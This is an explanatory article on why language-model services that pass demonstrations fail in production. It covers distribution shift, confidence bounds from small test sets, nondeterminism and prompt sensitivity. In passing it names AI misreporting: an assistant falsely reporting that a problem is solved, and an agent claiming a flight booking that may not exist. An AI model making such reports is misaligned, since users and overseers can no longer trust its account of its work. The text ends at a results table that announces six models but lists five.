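# Why language-model systems that work in demonstrations fail in production

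## What does it mean for production inputs to drift from demonstrations?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies build these models into software that answers customers, drafts documents, searches records or carries out tasks. Before release, they usually demonstrate the software with a few requests, the answers look right, and the project goes ahead. Real users then send requests that nobody tried, and some of the answers are wrong, often with no visible sign of error.

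Prediction software had this problem before language models did. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis-risk model that Epic sold to hundreds of US hospitals. It performed "substantially worse" in practice than the vendor claimed. The problem is wider for language models because they accept any request a person can type. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes failures that go unnoticed during a successful demonstration and emerge under realistic conditions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners who build agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Reliability was the main development challenge among those with a system in real use.

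The system behaves differently when requests differ from those in the demonstration, and people misjudge which requests will cause this. A manager who has watched the software solve a hard case will tend to assume that it can handle an easy one, as a competent employee could.

### The system and its parts

Users never deal with the model alone. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the following as parts of the service:

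- the model's weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed;
- the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions;
- the decoding settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the input;
- filters, stored results, permissions, and the routing that sends a request to one model or another.

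Many systems also have tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an account or book a flight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that a test of an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together". The harness is the software that handles inputs and tool calls.

Most developers control only the parts around the model. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose weights the vendor does not release, and 14 used a model without adjusting its weights. These teams write the instructions, choose the documents and set the permissions, and any of these can cause a wrong answer. If the search step fetches last year's price list, even a flawless model will quote last year's prices. Vinay adds that teams often blame the wrong part, for instance by faulting the model's reasoning when the request was ambiguous.

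In an invented case modelled on one of Zhao's, a phone company has a customer-support assistant that can read the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account. It answers billing questions and can recommend that a human colleague take over, but it cannot change anything in the account. The developer demonstrates it to the company's managers with twenty questions like "Why is my March bill higher than my February bill?" Each question is short, polite, in English and about one thing, and the answers satisfy everyone.

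After release, a customer writes four paragraphs, half of them in Spanish. The company has charged her twice, the second charge caused a late fee, and a shop assistant promised her a discount that never appeared. She is furious and wants to know whether she should cancel. Her message, which resembles none of the twenty demonstration questions, contains three billing questions, a promise that no document records, and a request for advice.

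### Demonstration, benchmark, pilot and production

Developers try out a system in several settings, which differ mainly in who chooses the requests. The table uses the definitions of benchmark, pilot and production from the survey by Pan and colleagues.

| Setting | Who chooses the requests | What follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The developer or seller, who picks a few | The presenter explains it or tries another |
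| Benchmark | Test designers, who fix a set of tasks with expected outputs | The score falls |
| Pilot | A limited group of real users | Those users bear it, often with staff close by |
| Production | All the intended users, in live operation | Users and the company bear it |

A team does not have to go through all four. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Teams like these get much of their evidence about realistic requests only after real people start sending them.

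A prepared list of prompts can make a system look better or worse than it is when people use it. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested several applications with prepared prompts and also let people use them in realistic settings. It scored the risk that an application was invalid or unreliable on a scale up to 10, with higher scores worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the prepared prompts and 2.36 with people. An assistant that was supposed to discuss television series without spoilers went from 2.29 to 4.29. A meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 2.80, possibly because its prepared prompts were awkward. They included a request for hamburgers for a coeliac patient and another for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Each prepared list held between three and eight prompts, far too few to establish the usual size of the gap.

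### The kinds of distribution shift

Let P(x) be the probability that a system receives input x, and P(y|x) the probability that y is the right answer to x. Their product, P(x) · P(y|x), is the probability that the system receives x and that y is the right answer. A distribution shift is a difference in either factor between the setting where the system was built or tested and the setting where people use it.

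Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use these two factors to classify research on how language software handles new data. In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes; in a concept shift, only P(y|x) changes; in a full shift, both change. Hupkes and colleagues also call a concept shift a "label shift", but *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each answer.

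For a support desk it helps to split P(x) once more. Zhao distinguishes a demand, which is the thing a customer needs done, from the many concrete inputs in which customers express it. If P(d) is the frequency of the demand d, and K(x|d) is the frequency with which customers who have that demand send the input x, then

P(x) = Σ P(d) · K(x|d), summed over all demands d.

The mix of requests is P(d). After a price rise, disputes about charges largely replace questions about payment dates, although customers word each dispute much as they did before. Disputes now make up most of the assistant's work, when they used to be a small part of it and possibly one it handled poorly.

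K(x|d) is the form a request x takes given the demand d. A customer with a double charge may dictate her complaint into a phone, without punctuation and in two languages, but the right answer is the same as for someone who types a tidy question about the same problem. The mix of demands and their form are less separate than the formula implies, since an angry message may also ask for an apology or a human being, which changes the demand.

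P(y|x) describes which answer y is correct for a given input x, and it can change even when the inputs don't. If a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, the old answer to the same question becomes wrong. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a similar example from banking, where a new loan policy changes which applicants count as good risks. The correct answer can also depend on the setting. Hupkes and colleagues point out that "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

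The mascara case also suggests a remedy, which is to state in the input which product the review is about. The same words then no longer need two different answers, because the concept shift has become a change in the input. Retrieval can do this for the billing assistant. If the search step fetches the new refund policy, the input changes along with the right answer, but if the document store still holds the old policy, the input looks the same as before and the answer is wrong. The damage from a policy change therefore depends heavily on retrieval, which a demonstration barely tests.

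Real shifts usually combine several changes, and each calls for a different repair. Cai and colleagues worked out how to divide a loss of performance among them. In one of their examples, a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Call the old setting A and the new one B, and let S be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. Write old(·) for the error rate when right answers follow the old pattern, and new(·) for the error rate when they follow the new one. Then

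new(B) − old(A) = [old(S) − old(A)] + [new(S) − old(S)] + [new(B) − new(S)].

The terms on the right cancel in pairs, so the equation always holds. What it adds is a separate meaning for each bracket:

- old(S) − old(A) is the loss from a larger share of people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The developer can give such people more weight in training.
- new(S) − old(S) is the loss from a changed relation between people's characteristics and their employment. The developer needs fresh answers from Maryland, or some missing piece of information that accounts for the difference.
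- new(B) − new(S) is the loss on people who were rare or absent in the old data. The developer has to go and find more of them.

The middle bracket makes sense only for inputs that could occur in both the demonstration and production. The demonstration's twenty tidy questions overlap very little with the long, angry, bilingual messages that arrive in production. A developer with only these to compare cannot tell whether the assistant failed because the message was strange or because the right answer had changed.

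It is not settled which kind of change does the most harm to language models. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which changes in P(y|x) were the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. But when Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments on language software, they found that the vast majority of the research dealt with covariate shift. A developer who follows that research and prepares only for odd wording may miss the more harmful changes.

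### Drift from what?

The census model had one training dataset, and its developers could count the people from each group in it. A customer's message to the billing assistant can be compared with three datasets. The vendor first trains the language model on an enormous collection of general text, a stage known as pretraining, and then on examples of requests with good responses. Finally, the assistant's developer writes a test set, which may contain only the twenty questions. A message can be very different from any one of these datasets and still be similar to the other two.

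Developers can usually inspect the test set but not the training data. Hupkes and colleagues observe that pretraining collections are so large, and so often closed to the public, that it is very hard to analyse how they relate to any test data. Many researchers therefore assume that a shift exists without checking. Researchers who train their own models can compare new prompts with their training data, which a company that rents a closed model cannot do. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared later prompts with the ones used in further training and measured shifts over time, between groups of users and between places.

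An input's distance from the test set is therefore a poor predictor of whether the assistant will fail on it. A message in Spanish looks risky to the developer because none of the twenty test questions is in Spanish, but the pretraining text almost certainly contains a lot of Spanish, and the assistant may handle the message well. A question about one of the company's own tariffs may be riskier, even if half the test questions name that tariff. The name may appear almost nowhere in the pretraining text, so the assistant would depend entirely on the retrieved document to know what the tariff includes.

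### Operational profile, failure and the judge

Software reliability engineers have long called the pattern of real use an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over a system's inputs, based on how often each occurs in actual operation. For the billing assistant, the profile would list inputs such as double charges, late fees and missing discounts, each with its share of the traffic. It would also separate languages and multi-part messages if the assistant handles those differently. Reliability is the probability of operation without failure over a stated period or number of tasks. It depends on the profile, so the same assistant can be reliable for customers with one phone and a fixed tariff but unreliable for small firms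 with thirty phones. Accuracy is a narrower measure, the share of right answers on one fixed dataset, which may not resemble anyone's actual use.

Zhao defines a failure as the system not providing the required service under the specified conditions, so someone must first specify the service. Zhao treats one billing dispute as one unit, which begins with the customer's request and ends with an answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a limit on the length of the conversation. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that the problem is solved. The company decides whether a handover counts as a failure. A company with plenty of staff may welcome handovers, while one that bought the assistant to reduce calls may not.

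The procedure that decides whether a failure occurred is called the oracle. It may be a written rule, an automatic check, a human reviewer or another language model, and it can make mistakes or check the wrong thing. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If a company rewrites its marking rules, its measured failure rate can change even if the assistant and the customers do not. Zhao therefore distinguishes changes in the service, its use and the judging, since each undermines a different part of the earlier evidence.

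Replies are easy to judge in a demonstration because the presenter chose the questions and knows the answers. In production, messages come without expected answers, and often the only person who judges the reply is the customer, who asked because she did not know. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of models. The versions adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and their error rates are no guide to current models. But a customer who has not read the refund policy still cannot tell from a fluent reply whether the deadline it gives is wrong.

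## How much can a successful demonstration tell us?

The managers who watched the billing assistant answer twenty questions used that small sample to predict how it would respond to thousands of customers. Their prediction is only as reliable as the sample. Engineers worked out most of the relevant reasoning decades ago for other kinds of software, and Zhao applies it to language models.

### Frequency times failure

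Zhao begins with a formula for safety equipment, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency:

failure probability = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)), summed over all requests x.

A system's failure rate is the combined frequency, in the operational profile, of the requests whose responses the oracle judges to be failures. One failing request that makes up 5% of the traffic therefore lowers reliability as much as fifty failing requests that make up 0.1% each.

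The formula assumes that the system always gives the same response to the same request, that it starts each request afresh, that nobody alters it during the assessment, and that the oracle makes no mistakes. Language models usually break the first assumption because they choose words partly at random. The simplest fix is to replace the verdict of 0 or 1 with a probability of failure for each request. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls this the "latent failure probability", and one good answer does not prove that it is zero.

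Nobody can list every message a customer might send, so an assessor sorts requests into groups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, forms groups of roughly equal difficulty and estimates each group's share of requests from a log of past use. The overall success rate is then the average of the groups' success rates, weighted by their shares.

Suppose the billing assistant gets 98% of routine questions right and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of questions are routine, its overall success rate is

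0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 60% = 94.2%.

If a price rise brings in so many disputes that only 60% of questions are routine, it is

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

The failure rate has almost tripled, from 5.8% to 17.2%, although the assistant is unchanged and no worse at either kind of question. The demonstration does not reveal this, because an assistant that answers 98% of routine questions correctly will get twenty in a row right about two times in three, however many hard questions its customers later ask.

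Zhao cites a case with real scores, from the work of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. They gave language models two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting the two scores by three assumed shares of RACE-H questions gives these overall success rates:

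| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o looks good or poor depending on the assumed mix of questions, while the mix hardly matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose the shares themselves rather than measuring actual use. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is also odd, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82.0% on the same test, so the case is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself. The same arithmetic applies to any system with uneven abilities, and a buyer who has seen a system answer only one kind of question cannot know how uneven its abilities are.

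### What twenty clean answers prove

Suppose the developer had drawn the twenty questions at random from real customers' requests, and that success on one question did not change the odds of success on the next. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the probability of twenty successes is (1 − p)^20. An assistant that fails on 5% of requests would succeed on all twenty 36% of the time, and one that fails on 10% would do so 12% of the time. At a failure rate of 13.9%, the probability drops to 5%, the conventional statistical cutoff. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 14%, so even under these ideal conditions, the company could not rule out that the assistant fails on one request in eight.

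To bring the bound below 2.5%, the developer needs 119 answers, all correct, because 119 is the smallest n for which 0.975^n is less than 0.05. If one answer is wrong, the number rises to 188. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) approximates the 95% bound as 3/n after n independent successes and no failures. By the same rule, showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

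The 95% confidence level and the 2.5% failure rate are easy to confuse. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to programs that learn by trial and error, explains that the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample, while the acceptable failure rate is how much risk the operator will tolerate. A company can be 95% confident in a bound and still find a 5% failure rate unacceptable.

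Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similarly discouraging result by starting from an observer's beliefs. If the observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run at least that long again without failing. The equivalent calculation for the twenty questions gives a 51% chance that the next twenty answers will also be right. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the assistant could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the demonstration.

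All these figures assume that the questions are random and independent, and a presenter's questions are neither. A clean run is very likely if the developer tried thirty questions beforehand and kept the twenty that worked, or kept rewriting the system prompt until all twenty answers were right. The audience sees twenty successes in either case, but the 14% bound no longer applies to customers' requests.

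Related questions also weaken the evidence. If five of the twenty ask about late fees in slightly different words, the assistant will probably get all five right or all five wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses this problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. When the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. When they are partly correlated, survey statisticians use a formula from Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to testing language models. The formula divides the number of observations by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Twenty questions in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as fewer than seven independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the bound from 14% to about 36%.

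The count should also include only cases in which the failure could have occurred. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tests software that checks whether an agent has finished its work. The software wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately broken pieces of work, and the paper reports a false-acceptance rate of "at most 1.8%" rather than zero, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above. An earlier version gave 1.4% because it divided by 271 cases, including 62 sound pieces of work that could not have been wrongly accepted.

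Many demonstrations can lead to the same mistake. A random sample of twenty questions from the 90/10 mix would contain about two hard ones. Correct answers to two hard questions would give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate for hard questions, and the eighteen routine answers would not lower it. The developer's actual twenty questions were all routine, so they put no limit on that failure rate.

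### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Filling the next test with the hardest questions anyone can think of is useful, but the resulting failure rate will not be the one that customers experience. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", in which testers hunt for defects so that programmers can remove them, from "operational testing", in which testers imitate real use and wait for failures. Zhao calls the second kind acceptance testing and compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, while an examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving.

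The number of defects found is a poor substitute for a failure rate because some defects cause failures far more often than others. The standard evidence is a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, and customers might never notice a change that small. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

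Littlewood and Strigini explain why such faults remain. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, and each further improvement takes longer. In their data from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not. A developer who rewrites the billing assistant's instructions after one bad answer has the same problem, since the earlier good answers came from a different version.

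These arguments favour operational testing, but not conclusively. Frankl and colleagues compared it mathematically with hunting for defects, asking which would leave a program more reliable once programmers had fixed every failure found. They constructed cases favouring each approach. Hunting for defects depends on testers guessing correctly where to look, and otherwise wastes effort. The analysis also treated all failures as equally serious. If a billing assistant reveals one customer's account to another once in 50,000 conversations, the fault barely affects its failure rate, but the company would still want to know about it before release. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend testing representative conditions first and then deliberately probing the boundaries, because random tests may rarely include the riskiest conditions.

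Testers have some reason to hope that searching for a language model's failures will pay off, because the failures can cluster around particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. When it had to take 2/7 of 84, for example, it answered 12 instead of 24. For two other models, on other problems, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of the errors. Someone who tried twenty versions of a problem could easily miss the bad value, and a customer whose account contained it would run into the error repeatedly.

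A test that concentrates on such weak spots can still yield an honest failure rate if the tester corrects for the concentration. Suppose the billing company tests 200 questions, half routine and half hard, and the assistant fails on 2 of the routine ones and 40 of the hard ones. The raw failure rate is 42/200, or 21%, which describes nobody's experience. To correct it, the tester multiplies each result by the question's share in real use divided by its share in the test. With the 90/10 mix, each routine failure counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each hard failure 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times:

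(2 × 1.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 200 = 5.8%.

This is the failure rate from the earlier calculation. If the mix changes to 60/40, the weights become 1.2 and 0.8, and the same 200 results give a failure rate of 17.2% with no new tests. The developer also has 40 failures on hard questions to study, whereas a random sample of 200 from the 90/10 mix would have produced about eight.

Kim and colleagues automated this procedure. Their program learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often, and then reweights the results. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision, although in one of the less favourable cases the saving was less than fourfold. It could also distinguish between models that would have had equally perfect scores on an ordinary test. On one problem, two such models had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. However, arithmetic problems with blanks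 are unusually convenient to test because a computer can generate them endlessly and calculate every answer. It is unclear how much of the saving would remain for customers' complaints, which can't be generated by filling in blanks.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the same double benefit, finding failures and estimating accuracy, in models that classify program code, for instance as vulnerable or safe. They compared 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models. Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty was good for finding failures early, while choosing them by the model's internal representation of the input was more dependable for estimating accuracy. The methods borrowed from statistical sampling did not systematically sacrifice one aim for the other. The results varied considerably between tasks and models, and the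 study left out models that write text or code, so it supports the general principle more than any particular method.

Zhao points out that reweighting cannot replace observations the tester never made. If the 200 questions include no messages in Spanish, no choice of weights will show how the assistant handles them. Very large weights are also a warning sign, because they let a few results determine the whole estimate.

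### A claim the company could check

Zhao proposes that, before testing, a company should write down what it wants to establish. In his example, which uses a billing service like the one described here, the company accepts a particular version of the service only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per billing-dispute conversation. The claim covers a specified population of customers for a limited period, and lapses if the service or its use changes beyond stated limits. The 2.5% figure is illustrative. A service with exactly that failure rate would produce about 25 serious failures in every 1,000 disputes.

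Suppose the tests then produce 13 serious failures in 720 independent conversations. The estimated failure probability is about 1.8%, with an upper bound of about 2.9%. Although the estimate is below 2.5%, the company does not accept the service under the rule, because the evidence is still compatible with a failure rate that it has called unacceptable. The service may well be good enough, and the company can test more to find out. If it continued to 1,400 conversations and saw 25 serious failures in total, the estimate would still be about 1.8%, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5%.

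The bound is only as trustworthy as its assumptions. The company has to know who its customers are and what they ask, and it has to account for conversations being related to one another. Graders' mistakes, which a later section discusses, add further uncertainty. Zhao presents the scheme as a research programme. The individual tools, such as confidence bounds and reweighting, are well established, but nobody has yet shown that the combined method predicts how often a language-model service will fail after release. Some services may have too little data to support any claim, and he accepts that the right output may then be a statement saying so.

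### What a demonstration does establish

One success proves that something is possible. If the assistant reads an unfamiliar bill and correctly explains a double charge, the system can do this at least sometimes. That matters early in a project, when the main doubt is whether the idea can work at all. The proof is weaker if the answer was already in the system's instructions or the presenter needed many attempts to get it.

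A demonstration can also expose a very unreliable system. An assistant that gets only 60% of its questions right would answer twenty independent questions all correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. Twenty correct answers to questions that the developer did not select or rehearse are therefore strong evidence that the error rate is not that high, at least for questions of the same kind. Zhao likewise defends capability tests as a way to compare models and notice when a new version has become worse.

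The managers could have learned more from the same meeting by bringing their own questions. Twenty correct answers to unrelated messages drawn at random from last month's correspondence would have justified the 14% bound for customers who write like last month's. The sample would probably also have included a message from a customer who was angry or who wrote in two languages.

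## Why does a system fail on a request it has already handled?

In a demonstration, a billing assistant correctly answers the question "Why is my March bill higher than my February bill?" After release, a customer asks the same question about a very similar bill and gets a wrong answer, though nobody has changed the assistant or the company's policies. Answers can vary even when customers mean the same thing, because the software chooses words partly by chance, the hardware can round numbers differently from one run to the next, and the model can respond differently after a small change in the text.

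### The same words, a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a token that starts a wrong explanation has a 10% probability, about one customer in ten will get an answer that starts that way. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer every time.

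The same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or together with other prompts. Yet many developers rely on the same prompt always producing the same text when they test and grade their systems, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch to save time, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so the same request can give different results in different batches.

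The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". The probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the model wrote a different word. It then generated the rest of the response from that different word. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a test in which researchers at Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model and got 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.

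Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel calculations inside the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because the calculations normally used to run a language model give identical results whenever the batch is identical. The dispute matters little to a customer, who can't tell how many other people are writing to the company at that moment. Her question may get the right answer at night but a wrong one on the day the bills go out, when more people are writing.

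How often this turns a right answer into a wrong one depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12 setups, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a short set of competition mathematics problems, but only about 1 point on a larger set of problems. The two models that wrote out long reasoning before answering varied more, because a long text has more near-ties between possible next words. The variation almost vanished when the models used a more precise number format.

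Operators can also make the order of addition independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing so. Fixing the order makes failures easier to reproduce and study, but it doesn't make them less frequent. If a near-tie is resolved in favor of the wrong token, every customer who sends those exact words under the same conditions will get the wrong answer.

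### The same request in other words

Most customers won't use the exact words from the demonstration. The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from an older paper, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the spacing, capital letters, separators and numbering in prompts. On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between its best and worst formats. That was an extreme case, and the median gap was 7.5 points across the models they tested with ten formats per task, and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a wider search. More recently, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reported shifts of 30 points from changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt.

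Some of this sensitivity came from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. On a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates under a common automatic scoring method. When a language model judged whether the meaning of each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The first method had marked correct answers as wrong because they came in an unexpected form.

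However, individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. On the science test, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 14% of the questions, although its average barely moved. The share was 27% across all six tests and 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A customer sees only the answer to her own question, so these percentages reflect her experience better than the average does.

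A developer cannot solve this by finding the best wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that a single template was rarely the best for every example. In the four small open models tested, the interaction between template and example explained 54% of the variation in results on individual examples.

Newer models are much more consistent on tasks they do well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test under three styles of prompt. Between any two of those prompts, fewer than 3% of its answers can have changed, even if it never missed the same question under both.

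On harder tasks, models still give inconsistent results when the wording changes. *FormInv* (2026) compared nine models on equivalent statements of the same mathematics. On difficult theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, its measure of inconsistency was at least 17% for every model. The two models that reasoned step by step had the lowest values. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about how customers phrase questions that are hard for the assistant than about how they phrase routine ones.

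Sometimes the developer's own software changes the prompt. System prompts often include the current date, and *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested models while changing only that date. Across the days of 2024, a model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions unrelated to the date, and by up to 14 points on school mathematics. The usual variation was smaller, at less than 1% of the average score for one small model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 varied by up to 4 points within a single week but scored exactly the same in a repeat test with the same date, so a developer who reran a demonstration on the same day would not have seen the variation.

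*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar problem with models asked to rank genes from a fixed table. Some gave nearly the same list every time they received the same prompt, but a very different list when the prompt changed slightly. The two prompts differed a little in emphasis, so some of the change may have been legitimate. Still, ten identical answers to one wording are not evidence that a model will answer another wording the same way.

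In a system with retrieval, the wording also affects which documents the model receives. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) reworded 30 queries to systems that search the web before answering. The set of cited websites changed for 83% of the queries with GPT-5.4 and for all of them with three Gemini models. These figures are not error rates, because different sources can support the same correct answer. But if the billing company's document store holds both the old refund policy and the new one, a slight rewording could determine which one the assistant retrieves.

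Finally, two customers can send the same question with different figures. The arithmetic tests by Kim and colleagues showed that a single number can cause most of a model's errors on a problem. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) took school arithmetic problems that models had solved and replaced the numbers with other small ones. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step problems, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two simpler sets.

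### Counting repeated successes

Two measures describe how much a system's results vary. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

If a system has a 90% chance (p) of handling a request correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. A programmer who can generate four solutions, test them and keep one that works can rely on pass@4. The relevant figure is pass^4 for a company that needs to handle the same case correctly for four customers in a row, and p for a single customer who asks once.

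Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times and count c successes. They then ask what would happen if they picked k of the n runs at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Now take a family of four equivalent prompts and run each one six times. Suppose three prompts succeed on all six runs and the fourth succeeds on five. The accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. For each of the three perfect prompts, pass^4 is 1. For the fourth, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four runs, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15. The chance that four runs of every prompt all succeed is

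1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%.

This measure is very strict because it requires sixteen correct answers. The result for one family is only a rough estimate, but the average over many families is informative.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without rising steam in a picture. The Google researchers kept a task only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, layouts or word order, and kept only those that at least one of seven models failed, so a variant could qualify with one wrong answer out of 28.

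Four people tried each original task without calculators, search or AI. On the 315 candidate tasks, 80.3% of their answers were right. Kelly and colleagues dropped the tasks that fewer than three of the four people solved, and removed others after checking for ambiguity. This left 136 families of four prompts, 544 prompts in all. On the original tasks in these families, 90.8% of people's answers were right, a higher figure partly because Kelly and colleagues had removed the tasks people found hard.

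Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict family measure. The table shows results for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | All four prompts right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
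| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
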